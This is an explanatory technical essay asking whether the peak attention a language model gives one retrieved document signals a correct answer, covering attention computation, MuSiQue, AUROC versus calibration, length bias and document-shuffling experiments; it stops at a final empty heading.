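# Whether the peak attention a language model gives one context document signals that its answer is correct

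## How a model attends to documents, and what a confidence signal must do

Language models often answer questions from documents that a search system has put into the prompt. As a model writes its answer, it distributes attention over those documents in amounts that anyone running an open model can measure. *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues, 2025) reported that the largest amount given to any single document tends to be higher when the answer is correct. That would make this peak a convenient hint about whether to believe an answer, since it can be computed without knowing the right one. It is less clear how good the hint is and what it can be used for.

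Suppose someone asks a model "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" and supplies ten short documents. Document 7 contains the fact that Sam Nujoma was the first president. Document 3 contains the fact that Hifikepunye Pohamba succeeded Nujoma. The other eight are about related matters and don't help. The model returns a name. It may be Pohamba, which is right, or Nujoma, which is wrong, and both replies can look equally sure of themselves. (The question is a real one from a research dataset; the ten documents are an illustration.)

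Practitioners call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, a term that Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. A retriever searches a collection for text that seems relevant, and a generator, the language model, writes an answer from the question and the retrieved text. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, call it the default way to adapt a model to knowledge that its parameters do not hold. But the model can also give correct answers that the documents do not contain. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, Lewis and colleagues' system answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved document contained the answer. So a correct answer does not prove that the model got it from the documents, which complicates any measure based on attention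 to them.

### Tokens, heads and attention weights

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and revises those vectors in a series of layers. Attention is the step that moves information from one token to another. Attention in current language models comes from the Transformer, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*.

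For the token it is working on, the model computes a query vector. For every token that this one may draw on, it computes a key vector and a value vector. Multiplying the query with a key, and scaling the result, gives a raw score $z$ for that pair of tokens. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores into attention weights:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

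Attention weights are shares that always sum to 1, so a document can get a large share because it matches the query well or because nothing else in the prompt scores highly. If three tokens have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If only the third token's score changes, from 0 to 2, the weights become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The first token loses more than a third of its weight even though its own score is the same.

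Each layer runs several of these computations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own learned settings. Qwen2.5 7B, the open model that Huang and colleagues analyzed most closely, has 28 layers with 28 heads each, so every token has 784 sets of weights, each summing to 1. There is no single figure for the attention a document receives until someone chooses how to add and average these weights. Some of the weight also goes to the instruction, the question and any part of the answer the model has already written, so the documents' share is less than 1.

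An attention weight shows where the model picked up information, which may not be where that information originated. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that from the second layer onwards, tokens attend to vectors that earlier layers have already mixed, rather than to the raw input. A large weight on a word in document 7 in a middle layer may therefore be carrying information from document 3.

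### The causal mask and document order

Most of today's well-known models use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues implemented this by setting the raw scores for later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes those weights exactly zero while the remaining weights still sum to 1. The mask is needed because these models learn by predicting the next token, and without it they could copy that token instead of predicting it.

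In the Namibia question, document 3 (Pohamba succeeded Nujoma) comes before document 7 (Nujoma was the first president). Because of the mask, the model has no access to document 7 when it processes document 3, so its vectors for document 3 cannot reflect that Nujoma was the first president unless the model learned this in training. If the two documents were swapped, the vectors for document 3 could include this information from document 7.

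The prompt that Huang and colleagues used adds to this by giving the instruction first, then the documents, then the question, so the model processes every document before it reaches the question. Only the question and answer tokens can attend to all the documents, so much of the combining of information across documents has to happen there. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested repeating the question before the documents. This made performance on a synthetic lookup task almost perfect but barely changed the pattern of results for questions over several documents. Encoder-decoder models such as Google's Flan-T5 read the prompt without a causal mask, so tokens in any document can attend to any other document.

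A causal model may change its answer when the same ten documents are reordered, though a reader would not. *Stable-RAG* (2026) put the top five documents for each question into all 120 possible orders, and the final answer could change with the order. Ten documents have 3,628,800 possible orders. According to Wu and colleagues, the causal mask also shifts attention towards early positions, whatever text is there, which is one source of positional bias.

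### Multi-hop questions and MuSiQue

The Namibia question is a multi-hop question, which means that answering it takes facts from two or more documents. Documents 3 and 7 are its gold documents, which contain the information needed for the answer, and the other eight are distractors. Document 3 is also the last-hop document, which is used in the final step of reasoning and contains the answer. A signal based on one document is slightly odd here because the question needs two. A model could concentrate its attention on document 3 and guess that Nujoma is the right predecessor.

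Huang and colleagues worked mainly with MuSiQue, a dataset that Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) designed to make that sort of guess harder. Trivedi's team chained together single-step questions from five existing datasets. Two questions could form a pair if the answer to the first was a named entity that appeared in the second. Crowd workers then wrote each chain as one natural question of two to four hops.

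Trivedi and colleagues worried that models could take shortcuts. If a model gets each hop right with probability 0.8, independently, it gets a four-hop question right about 41% of the time (0.8 to the fourth power). But if it can answer the final sub-question without the earlier ones, extra hops don't lower its accuracy. So they blanked out the earlier answer in each second question, gave the question to trained question-answering models, and discarded it if the models still did well. They kept only 26.5% of the second questions. When they repeated the test on the finished validation questions, using models trained on the new dataset, 79.0% passed, so roughly a fifth of the final steps still looked answerable by a shortcut.

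Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, one gold paragraph per hop and the rest distractors, so a two-hop question has 18 distractors and a four-hop question has 16. Trivedi and colleagues chose the distractors from paragraphs that were gold for other questions, using the text of the sub-questions, with the intermediate answers removed, as search queries. Huang and colleagues report their results on the development set, which has 2,417 questions: 1,252 with two hops, 760 with three and 405 with four.

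The questions are hard for a model of modest size. Qwen2.5 7B got 8.3% of the development questions right with no documents, and 28.6% with the documents when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Most of its answers were wrong, so a signal that identified the right ones would be useful.

### What someone might want from the signal

A person who has the model's answer to the Namibia question may want to know whether to accept it. They have one answer and one score, so they need a threshold. If the score is above it, they use the answer, and if it is below, they check by hand or let the system decline to reply. The same threshold has to work for the next question, which may be easier and come with longer documents, so this use depends on comparing scores between questions.

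Someone else may have run the model several times on the same question and documents, changing the order of the documents each time, and got Pohamba from some runs and Nujoma from others. To choose between these answers, they need a within-question comparison, where what matters is which run scores highest, not the general level of the scores.

An engineer who knows that an answer is wrong may want to find out why. Perhaps the retriever missed a document, or the model had both gold documents and failed to connect them. Tang and colleagues note that a poor choice before retrieval, such as a bad rewrite of the query, leads to a weaker answer "with no trace of where it was lost". A record of which documents drew attention can serve as that trace only if attention tracks what the model used. An attention score could separate right answers from wrong ones very well even if attention didn't track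 this.

### Ranking answers and stating probabilities

The usual measure of how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. If three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.5, the correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Scores assigned at random would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

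Calibration is a different property. A score is calibrated if 70% of the answers given a confidence of 0.7 are correct, and likewise for every other value. A common summary is expected calibration error, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) adopted as its main measure. It groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, giving more weight to bins with more answers.

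Imagine 200 answers in two groups of 100. In group A 60 are correct, and in group B 20 are. Here are three ways to score them, where every answer in a group gets the same score:

| Score for group A | Score for group B | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 |

The top row is badly overconfident and the middle row is perfectly calibrated, but both have the same AUROC because they rank the answers identically and AUROC depends only on order. The bottom row gives every answer a confidence equal to the overall accuracy, 80 out of 200, so it is also perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate correct answers from incorrect ones. *CALIBER* (2026) warns about this problem.

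Peak attention belongs in the top row at best, because it can rank answers by how likely they are to be correct but doesn't give that likelihood. It is an amount of attention, and nothing in its definition ties a given value to a given accuracy. Turning it into a statement like "70% likely to be correct" would require fitting a conversion on answers already marked right or wrong, and there is no reason to expect that conversion to carry over to another model. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) chose AUROC for a similar reason in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, since the confidence scores they studied could have the order right and the scale wrong.

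Even AUROC can be misleading when it is calculated over answers to different questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are correct, and all ten score 1. One answer to the second is correct, and all ten score 0. AUROC is a high 0.9 over all twenty answers, but only 0.5, or chance level, within each question. The score shows which question the model is more likely to answer correctly, but it doesn't help choose among answers to the same question.

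Conversely, a score can rank the right answer above the wrong one within every question and still have a pooled AUROC below 1. Suppose the right and wrong answers to one question score 0.3 and 0.2, and those to another score 0.9 and 0.8. The right answer scores higher within both questions, but the pooled AUROC is only 0.75 because the wrong answer to the second question outscores the right answer to the first. Peak attention could have this problem if something unrelated to correctness shifts it from question to question.

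A well-calibrated confidence score can still be poor at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) tested four ways of getting a confidence score from nine models, using each score to weight votes among sampled answers. Asking the model for a 0 or 1 gave the lowest calibration error, 0.005 after rescaling, but when a right and a wrong answer to the same question were compared, the right one scored higher in only 52.2% of pairs. Using the probability the model assigned to the "1" gave six times the calibration error but favoured the right answer in 62.3% of pairs. With ten samples per question, weighting votes by this probability reduced the compute needed to reach a given accuracy by 46%, compared with 10% for the 0-or-1 score.

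## How peak attention is computed, and how it differs between right and wrong answers

Huang and colleagues compute peak attention, a single number per answer, from many attention weights. Most of their prompts are around 4,000 tokens or shorter. For a 4,000-token prompt and a three-token answer, Qwen2.5 7B, which has 784 attention heads, produces about nine million weights. The meaning of the final number depends on which of these weights are added and which are averaged.

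### From token weights to a document score

Huang and colleagues first divide the prompt into blocks: the instruction, each document and the question. For a block $X$ that attends and a block $Y$ that receives attention, they define grouped attention in layer $l$ and head $h$ as

$$G_{l,h}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n_X}\sum_{i\in X}\sum_{j\in Y}w^{(l,h)}_{ij}$$

Here $w^{(l,h)}_{ij}$ is the attention weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ in that layer and head, and $n_X$ is the number of tokens in $X$.

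The formula averages attention over the tokens that attend and sums it over the tokens that receive it. As a result, if the blocks cover everything a token can attend to, the token's grouped attention to all of them still sums to 1.

The information contribution (IC) score of a document $d$ in layer $l$ comes from treating each answer token as a block of its own:

$$\mathrm{IC}_l(d)=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{m}G_{l,h}(a_i,d)$$

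The answer has $n$ tokens, $a_1$ to $a_n$, and the layer has $m$ heads. The IC score is the share of each answer token's attention that goes to the whole document, averaged over the $n$ tokens and $m$ heads.

Take the Namibia question again, cut down to three documents. Document A is the last-hop document, which names Pohamba, document B is the other gold document, which names Nujoma as the first president, and document C is a distractor. The model answers "Pohamba", which it writes as two tokens, "Poh" and "amba", and the layer has two heads. If A consists of four tokens, and "Poh" gives them weights of 0.05, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 in head 1, then A's grouped attention there is 0.50. Invented values for the other cells complete the table:

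| | A | B | C | Instruction, question, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, "Poh" | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Head 1, "amba" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Head 2, "Poh" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Head 2, "amba" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Average (IC score) | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.325 |

The peak in this layer is 0.35, the largest of the three document scores. The calculation does not use information about which documents are gold, so it can be applied to new questions, but it can also give a wrong answer a high peak. If the model had answered "Nujoma" and copied the name from document B with equally strong attention, the peak would also have been 0.35.

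The IC formula does not make clear which attention weights belong to an answer token. A causal model chooses each new token at the position just before it, so the weights at "Poh" help to choose "amba", and the weights that help to choose "Poh" are at the last token of the prompt. Read literally, the formula excludes that last prompt token, even though the model chooses between Pohamba and Nujoma there. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses almost the same average but includes the last prompt token, because it averages the weights the model uses to generate each token. MuSiQue answers are short, so a single position can make up a large part of the average. Anyone reproducing the score should check which convention Huang and colleagues' released code follows.

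### Adding up the layers

An IC score is computed for one layer and can't exceed 1. Huang and colleagues report median peaks of 2.22 for correct answers and 1.72 for incorrect ones, so they must have combined layers. Their definitions and main text don't explain how. Only the axis label on a box plot in the appendix does, and it reads "sum of all layers". Qwen2.5 7B has 28 layers, so the medians average about 0.079 per layer for correct answers and 0.061 for incorrect ones.

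Even with the label, there are two ways to do the sum. Suppose the toy model has a second layer, in which A, B and C score 0.10, 0.30 and 0.15. Adding up each document's scores first gives 0.45, 0.50 and 0.275, so the peak is 0.50 and belongs to B. Taking the highest score in each layer first, and then adding, gives 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65, which belongs to no single document. The label fits the first version better, and so does the description of the peak as the largest attention to one document:

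$$\text{peak}=\max_{d}\sum_{l}\mathrm{IC}_l(d)$$

Summing over layers also makes peak attention depend on the model's depth. Qwen2.5 14B has 48 layers, so with the same average attention per layer, its peak would be 1.7 times that of the 7B model. A threshold that works for one model must therefore be rescaled for the other.

### Right and wrong answers, layer by layer

Before they combined the layers, Huang and colleagues plotted them one at a time for Qwen2.5 7B, with the documents in the order in which MuSiQue supplies them. They drew separate curves for each gold document, for the highest-scoring distractor and for the average distractor, with correct answers on one side and incorrect ones on the other. They did this for three versions of the model:

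- Answer Only is the model as released. The prompt ends with the opening of an answer box, so the model has to answer straight away without reasoning in writing. It gets 28.6% of the questions right.
- Finetuned is the same model after further training on MuSiQue's 19,938 training questions. It gets 58.1% right.
- Finetuned + Bi has the same training, but with a changed mask that lets the tokens of the context attend to each other in both directions. The model still writes its answer from left to right. It gets 63.0% right.

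When the answer is correct, the last-hop document has the highest score in all three versions. This is expected, since the model has to get the answer from it unless it can answer without the documents. When the answer is incorrect, the last-hop document leads the earlier gold documents by less, and attention is more even across the documents. In the Answer Only version, the top distractor scores almost as high as the gold documents.

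That near-tie means that the model still gives more attention to the gold documents than to a typical distractor, even when it answers wrongly. A two-hop question has 18 distractors, and the distractor curve follows whichever of them scores highest, while each gold curve follows one particular document. If the model's attention did not differ between gold documents and distractors, the highest-scoring of the 18 distractors would normally beat any given gold document.

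Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DSAS*, found the same thing with a different measure. They took 1,000 training questions from each of three multi-hop datasets, including MuSiQue, and compared good answers (an exact match with the reference) with bad ones (no word in common with it). In good answers, the supporting paragraphs got more attention and the others got less, with the largest gaps on MuSiQue. The supporting paragraphs still got more attention than the others in bad answers. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so the basic contrast doesn't depend on one model or one research group's code. Leaving out partly correct answers probably made the contrast larger than users would see in practice.

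In *Jevidence*, a more recent paper with a similar result, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on to pick out relevant passages from a model's attention, and compared its choices with evidence marked by human annotators. Their models choose from a fixed list of answers instead of writing one. The add-on could find the right evidence even when the model chose the wrong answer. Attention on the right text is therefore quite common when models answer wrongly, and right and wrong answers differ in how much of it there is.

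The plots are of limited use to anyone who wants a confidence signal. Drawing the last-hop document's curve requires a label identifying that document, which a user with a new question doesn't have. The correct and incorrect curves also cover different questions, because each question appears only once per version. The two sets may therefore differ in difficulty, document length or how familiar the subject is to the model. The "correct" curves of two versions also describe different sets of questions, with about 690 in Answer Only and about 1,520 in Finetuned + Bi.

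Scores are generally lower in Answer Only than in the two finetuned versions. Training on the task raised both accuracy and attention to the gold documents, which fits the idea that the two go together. A given score therefore means something different before and after finetuning, even though the architecture and number of layers are unchanged.

The curves move most in the same layers in all three versions. Huang and colleagues call these "retrieval" layers. The curves are less informative about the answer in other layers, and in the early layers they always show a small bump for a distractor, usually the last document. A sum over all 28 layers weights the early layers and the retrieval layers equally, so it probably dilutes any signal from the retrieval layers. Huang and colleagues don't compare the full sum with a sum over the retrieval layers alone.

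### What the two medians can and can't support

To compare median peak attention, Huang and colleagues put each question's documents into 20 random orders and ran the Answer Only model on each order, producing 48,340 answers from 2,417 questions. They pooled the answers and split them into correct and incorrect. The median peak is 2.22 in one group and 1.72 in the other, so the higher median is 29% above the lower.

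How useful that difference is depends on how widely the peaks scatter around the medians. Huang and colleagues show the scatter in the box plot but report no AUROC. As an illustration, suppose the peaks in both groups follow bell curves with the same standard deviation:

| Standard deviation of the peaks | AUROC with medians 2.22 and 1.72 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 |
| 1.0 | 0.64 |

The same two medians could thus occur whether the signal is good or weak. In the middle case, someone who accepted only answers with a peak above 2.22 would keep half of the correct answers and a fifth of the incorrect ones. About half of the accepted answers would still be wrong, because a model that is right 28.6% of the time gives far more incorrect answers than correct ones.

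Because the answers are pooled, the gap between the medians also mixes differences between questions with differences between shuffles of the same question. It could come entirely from easy questions having higher peaks. (It doesn't: accuracy also rises with the rank of the peak among a question's own shuffles.)

Huang and colleagues write that "all models" assign higher peak attention when they answer correctly. They measured accuracy for eight causal models and five Flan-T5 models, but their peak attention medians and layer-by-layer plots all come from Qwen2.5 7B. In context, "all models" may mean only the three versions of Qwen2.5 7B. They also report no calibration result.

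### Longer documents collect more attention

Grouped attention adds up the weights of all the tokens in a document, so a long document can score highly even if no single token stands out. For example, a document of 400 tokens with a weight of 0.0004 each scores 0.16. A document of 40 tokens with a weight of 0.001 each scores only 0.04, although each token has more than twice the weight.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LBR*, measured this effect in recommender systems, where a language model reads the titles or descriptions of items that someone has bought and predicts the next one. The total attention to an item rose roughly linearly with its number of tokens. They fit a line to this relationship and subtract its logarithm from the raw attention scores before the softmax, which cancels most of longer items' advantage. They studied product text rather than search results, but attention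 is summed over tokens in the same way for both.

*Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (Tran, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence, from search, that a long irrelevant document can draw more attention than a short relevant one. The researchers studied methods that use attention to re-sort search results by relevance. They collected over 4,000 cases in which the relevant document was at most a fifth as long as the longest irrelevant one. With attention summed over all heads, the relevant document outscored the long irrelevant one in only 27% of cases with Mistral 7B and 31% with Llama-3.1 8B. These figures rose to 57% and 59% with a known correction, which runs the prompt again with an empty query such as "N/A" and subtracts the attention each document gets in that run. The researchers deliberately chose extreme cases, and they measured attention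 from the query rather than from the answer.

Huang and colleagues do not correct peak attention for document length. Length alone can't explain differences in peak attention between shuffles of the same question, because every shuffle contains the same documents, but it can easily explain differences between questions. A user who applies a single threshold to many questions would then reject some answers only because their documents were short.

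*Found in the Middle* (2024) accounts for length by averaging the weights over a document's tokens. This creates the opposite problem, because a long document with one crucial sentence gets a low average. *DSAS* uses a measure between these two, adding up only the $K$ highest token weights in each paragraph. The three rules can pick three different documents, as in this invented example. Document D has 200 tokens, ten with a weight of 0.01 and the rest with 0.0001. Documents E and F are the short and the long document from above.

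| Document | Sum | Average | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: 200 tokens, ten of them with high weights | **0.119** | 0.0006 | **0.100** |
| E: 40 tokens, all at 0.001 | 0.040 | **0.0010** | 0.010 |
| F: 400 tokens, all at 0.0004 | **0.160** | 0.0004 | 0.004 |

The sum ranks F first and D second, the average ranks E first, and the top-ten rule ranks D first. D looks most like a document that contains an answer. Huang and colleagues report only the sum, so it is unknown whether the other rules would widen or narrow the gap between right and wrong answers.

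The peak also depends on the total attention the documents receive. If three documents score 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, the peak is 0.30. If the model shifts some attention to them from the instruction and the question, they might score 0.36, 0.12 and 0.12. The peak is now a fifth higher, but the top document still has 60% of the documents' total, so attention is no more concentrated among them. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) avoids this problem by rescaling the document scores in each layer to sum to 1. Without that step, a higher peak for correct answers could mean that the model focused more sharply on one document, or that it relied more on the documents in general and less on everything else. In Huang and colleagues' layer plots, attention is more even in wrong answers, which suggests that sharper focus on one document is at least part of the explanation.

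### What an average over heads can hide

Attention heads have different functions, but an average treats them all alike. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example in which a model must find the length of kicker Neil Rackers' shortest field goal in an account of a football game. One head in layer 19 puts high weights on "27", "21" and "25", the three relevant distances, while a head in layer 6 and another in layer 25 put high weights on unrelated parts of the text.

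Very few heads may matter for finding the right document. Tran and colleagues scored each head by how well it separates relevant documents from similar-looking irrelevant ones, and found that eight heads, less than 1% of the total, ranked documents better on average than all the heads together. On one dataset, results were best with nine heads in Mistral and four in Llama, and adding more heads often made the results worse. Using only the best heads also reduced the length problem. In the same lopsided cases as before, the relevant document won 56% of the time with Mistral and 58% with Llama, without any correction.

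Qwen2.5 7B has 28 heads per layer, so if one head switches from giving a document none of its attention to giving it all, the document's total over all layers rises by 1/28, or 0.036. A gap of 0.50 between the medians would take 14 heads making this complete switch, or many more shifting a little, so a handful of specialised heads can't produce it by themselves. Either attention differs across much of the model when the answer is correct, or something broader, such as document length or the documents' overall share of attention, accounts for part of the gap.

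One alternative to averaging all heads equally is to give the useful heads more weight. Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn a weight for each head by removing random parts of the context and recording how the probability of the model's answer changes. They describe plain averaging as unreliable because it identifies the influential text well in some models and very badly in others. Cheng and colleagues adapted the method by learning weights for each head's attention at the last position of the prompt and for its average attention over a few positions before that. Adding those earlier positions produced most of their improvement over the original method.

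Both methods use the weights to find text that influenced an answer or is relevant to it. Neither trains them to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and Cheng and colleagues' add-on works on wrong answers too. A peak computed from the best heads would probably point to the right document more often, but for that reason it might be high for both right and wrong answers.

### The score comes after the answer

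The IC score averages over answer tokens, so it can be computed only after the model has written an answer. This takes little computation for a single answer of a few words. Using peak attention to choose an order for the documents takes more, because the model has to answer the question in every order before the peaks can be compared.

Several related measures can be computed before the model finishes its answer. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) describes a method that scores each document after a single output token, by summing that token's attention weights on the document over all layers and heads. For a one-token answer, this equals the sum of IC scores over layers, up to a constant factor. The method then moves the highest-scoring documents to the end of the prompt before the model answers. In *DSAS*, Li and colleagues measured attention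 at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and still found a difference between good and bad answers. Tran and colleagues also need no output, since they use attention from the query's tokens to the documents.

So some of the difference between right and wrong answers is already there before the first word of the answer. Measuring over the finished answer also includes the attention that the model uses to complete what it has begun to write. For a name, much of that attention may be for copying. After "Poh", the model has to produce "amba", which it can copy from the document that contains the name. The same holds for a wrong name that the model copies from a distractor. Huang and colleagues don't report peaks for the first answer token alone, which would show whether the later tokens make the signal better or worse.

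## What happens when the same documents are shuffled

If the medians differed only because easy questions have higher peaks, the difference wouldn't help in choosing between two answers to the same question. Huang and colleagues ran each MuSiQue question 20 times, changing only the order of the documents, so their runs allow a fairer test.

Qwen2.5 7B answered once per document order in the Answer Only setup. It used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt leads to the same answer, barring tiny rounding differences in the hardware. If the model answers "Pohamba" in one run and "Nujoma" in another, the difference comes from the document order rather than from random sampling, which many other systems use.

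### Accuracy at each rank

Huang and colleagues then ranked each question's 20 runs by peak attention. Rank 1 contains the run with the highest peak for each question, and rank 20 contains the run with the lowest. Accuracy is 33.7% at rank 1 and declines towards rank 20. They write that the best order "almost doubles" the performance of the worst, which puts rank 20 at about 17% or 18%. By "best" they mean the order with the highest peak, which doesn't always give the right answer. For some questions, perhaps no order does.

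Every rank covers the same 2,417 questions, so the decline can't come from the top ranks having easier questions. It is also far too large to be chance, since the gap between the first and last ranks is about 16 points, with a standard error of roughly 1.2 points. Neighbouring ranks differ by less than a point on average, so a difference between ranks 6 and 7, for example, means little.

The average of the 20 accuracies is the model's mean accuracy over all the shuffles, which Huang and colleagues don't report for MuSiQue. If accuracy fell in equal steps from 33.7% to 17.5%, the mean would be 25.6%. But the model gets 28.6% with the documents in MuSiQue's original order, which is arbitrary, so the mean over shuffles is probably close to that. In that case, accuracy falls slowly over the upper ranks and faster near the bottom. A run at rank 1 would be about 5 points more accurate than average,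 and a run at rank 20 about 11 points less accurate. A peak that is low for its question would then be stronger evidence that the answer is wrong than a high peak would be that it is right.

Another experiment in the same paper seems at first to contradict this. When Huang and colleagues rearranged the gold documents to follow the order of the reasoning, this model's accuracy rose by only 0.7 points, and reversing that order lowered it by 1.8. They conclude that causal models without finetuning are insensitive to the order of the gold documents, yet this model is nearly twice as accurate at rank 1 as at rank 20.

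Both results can be true because average accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. For example, a new order might turn 200 right answers into wrong ones and 200 wrong answers into right ones. No single ordering policy benefits from such changes, but using a score to pick a favourable order for each question can raise accuracy.

### Keeping the answer with the highest peak

The decline suggests a simple rule with no threshold to set. The model answers the question in every document order, and the rule keeps the answer from the run with the highest peak. If the model answers "Nujoma" in 12 of the 20 orders and "Pohamba" in 8, the rule still returns "Pohamba" when one of those 8 runs has the highest peak.

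Huang and colleagues report that this raised accuracy on MuSiQue from 28.6% to 33.7%. The 28.6% is the accuracy with the documents in the dataset's original order, not the mean over the shuffles.

They repeated the test with 10 shuffles per question on two parts of 2WikiMultihopQA, another multi-hop dataset. Each question in these parts has two hops and comes with ten short documents, two of them gold. Compositional questions chain two facts, such as who directed a film and where that person was born. Inference questions ask for a relation that the documents only imply, such as who someone's grandfather is, which has to be worked out from two statements about parents. For these two sets, the baseline is the mean over the shuffles.

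| | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA, compositional | 2WikiMultihopQA, inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2,417 | 5,234 | 1,549 |
| Shuffles per question | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Accuracy in the original order | 28.59% | 42.19% | 13.82% |
| Mean accuracy over shuffles | not reported | 42.14% | 14.96% |
| Accuracy with the highest peak | 33.7% | 49.29% | 19.43% |
| Gain in points | 5.1, over original order | 7.15, over mean | 4.47, over mean |
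| Approximate 95% interval for the gain | 2.5 to 7.7 | 5.2 to 9.1 | 1.8 to 7.1 |

The choice of baseline makes almost no difference on the compositional questions. On the inference questions, the gain would be 5.6 points instead of 4.5 if measured from the original order.

Huang and colleagues give no error bars, so the intervals in the table are estimates from the published accuracies. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the standard formula, in which a model with accuracy $A$ on $N$ questions has a standard error of

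$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{N}}$$

For MuSiQue, the standard error is 0.92 points for the baseline and 0.96 for the selected answers. If the two were independent, the standard error of their difference would be 1.3 points (the square root of the sum of the squares), so a gain of 5.1 points is almost four standard errors from zero. The gain on the compositional questions is more than seven standard errors from zero, and the gain on the inference questions is a little over three.

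These intervals are probably too wide. Both accuracies come from the same questions, and a question that is hard in one order tends to be hard in another, so much of the variation cancels in the difference between them. An exact calculation needs the number of questions on which the rule changed a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse, which Huang and colleagues don't give. If the rule changed the outcome on a fifth of the MuSiQue questions, the standard error would be 0.9 points instead of 1.3.

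Treating all 48,340 MuSiQue answers as independent evidence would be the opposite mistake, because runs on the same question tend to succeed or fail together. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation results, cites work in which standard errors that account for repeated runs can be more than three times as large as naive ones. Here the naive standard error of the mean accuracy would be 0.2 points, but if document order never affected whether an answer was right, the true value would be 0.9, the same as for a single run per question.

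So the gains are unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions. Huang and colleagues also didn't tune the rule to the test questions, at least not in any obvious way, since it has no adjustable settings. But they measured the MuSiQue gain on the same questions where they noticed the pattern, which makes the 2WikiMultihopQA results valuable as a second test.

### What the gain would be worth in practice

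A random order is a weak baseline for many real systems, because a retriever normally ranks documents by relevance and that ranking can itself help the model. *Stable-RAG* reports that shuffling the top five documents for a finetuned Llama 3 8B lowered accuracy from 42.1% to 36.4% on Natural Questions and from 27.3% to 22.5% on HotpotQA, a multi-hop dataset. In such a system, a selection rule would have to make up about five points before it improved on the retriever's order. MuSiQue's original order has no such advantage, so the rule's gain on that dataset may be larger than a user with ranked documents would see.

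Running every order takes a lot of compute, but fewer orders might be enough. If accuracy fell in equal steps over the 20 ranks, picking the highest peak among five random shuffles would give about three quarters of the gain from twenty, and picking between two would give a bit over a third. If most of the fall comes at the lowest ranks, a few shuffles would do even better, since they would usually avoid a very bad order. Huang and colleagues report results for only one number of shuffles per dataset.

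Letting the model reason in writing helped more than selecting by peak attention did. With a prompt that asked for reasoning steps first, the same Qwen2.5 7B got 36.2% on MuSiQue from a single order, compared with 33.7% from twenty orders without reasoning. The gap was larger on the inference questions, where written reasoning raised accuracy in the original order from 13.8% to 49.5%, while the selection rule reached 19.4%. Reasoning uses extra output tokens, but a user who could run the model ten or twenty times could presumably handle those. The rule would be most useful if it improved accuracy on top of written reasoning, but there are no results on that.

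### What shuffling holds fixed

All 20 runs have the same question and documents, so differences in question difficulty, number of hops, the model's familiarity with the subject or document length can't affect the ranking. The accuracy-by-rank result is therefore the strongest evidence that peak attention has some connection with correctness that question difficulty doesn't explain.

The pooled medians also reflect differences between questions. One could remove these by subtracting each question's average peak from the peak in each of its 20 runs and comparing right and wrong answers again. Huang and colleagues don't report this comparison, though they have the data for it.

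Zhou and colleagues tested four other confidence scores on five reasoning models, using mathematics and science questions. The scores measure token-level certainty, which is how strongly a model favours its top choices for the next token. For every combination of model and score, certainty was better at identifying the questions that the model tended to get right than at picking out the right answers to a given question. For GPT-OSS-20B, all four scores were close to chance at the second task. Peak attention does better than chance at that task on the three datasets where Huang and colleagues tested it.

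When the same documents are shuffled, the runs differ in more than how well the model found the evidence. Each document's position in the prompt changes, which affects both attention and accuracy, and in many of the highest-peak orders the last-hop document is near the end. The answer can also change. "Hifikepunye Pohamba" has more tokens than "Nujoma", and the extra tokens of a long copied name could raise the peak whether the name is right or wrong. Right answers aren't generally longer than wrong ones, so this probably adds more noise than bias.

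### Choosing an answer and accepting one

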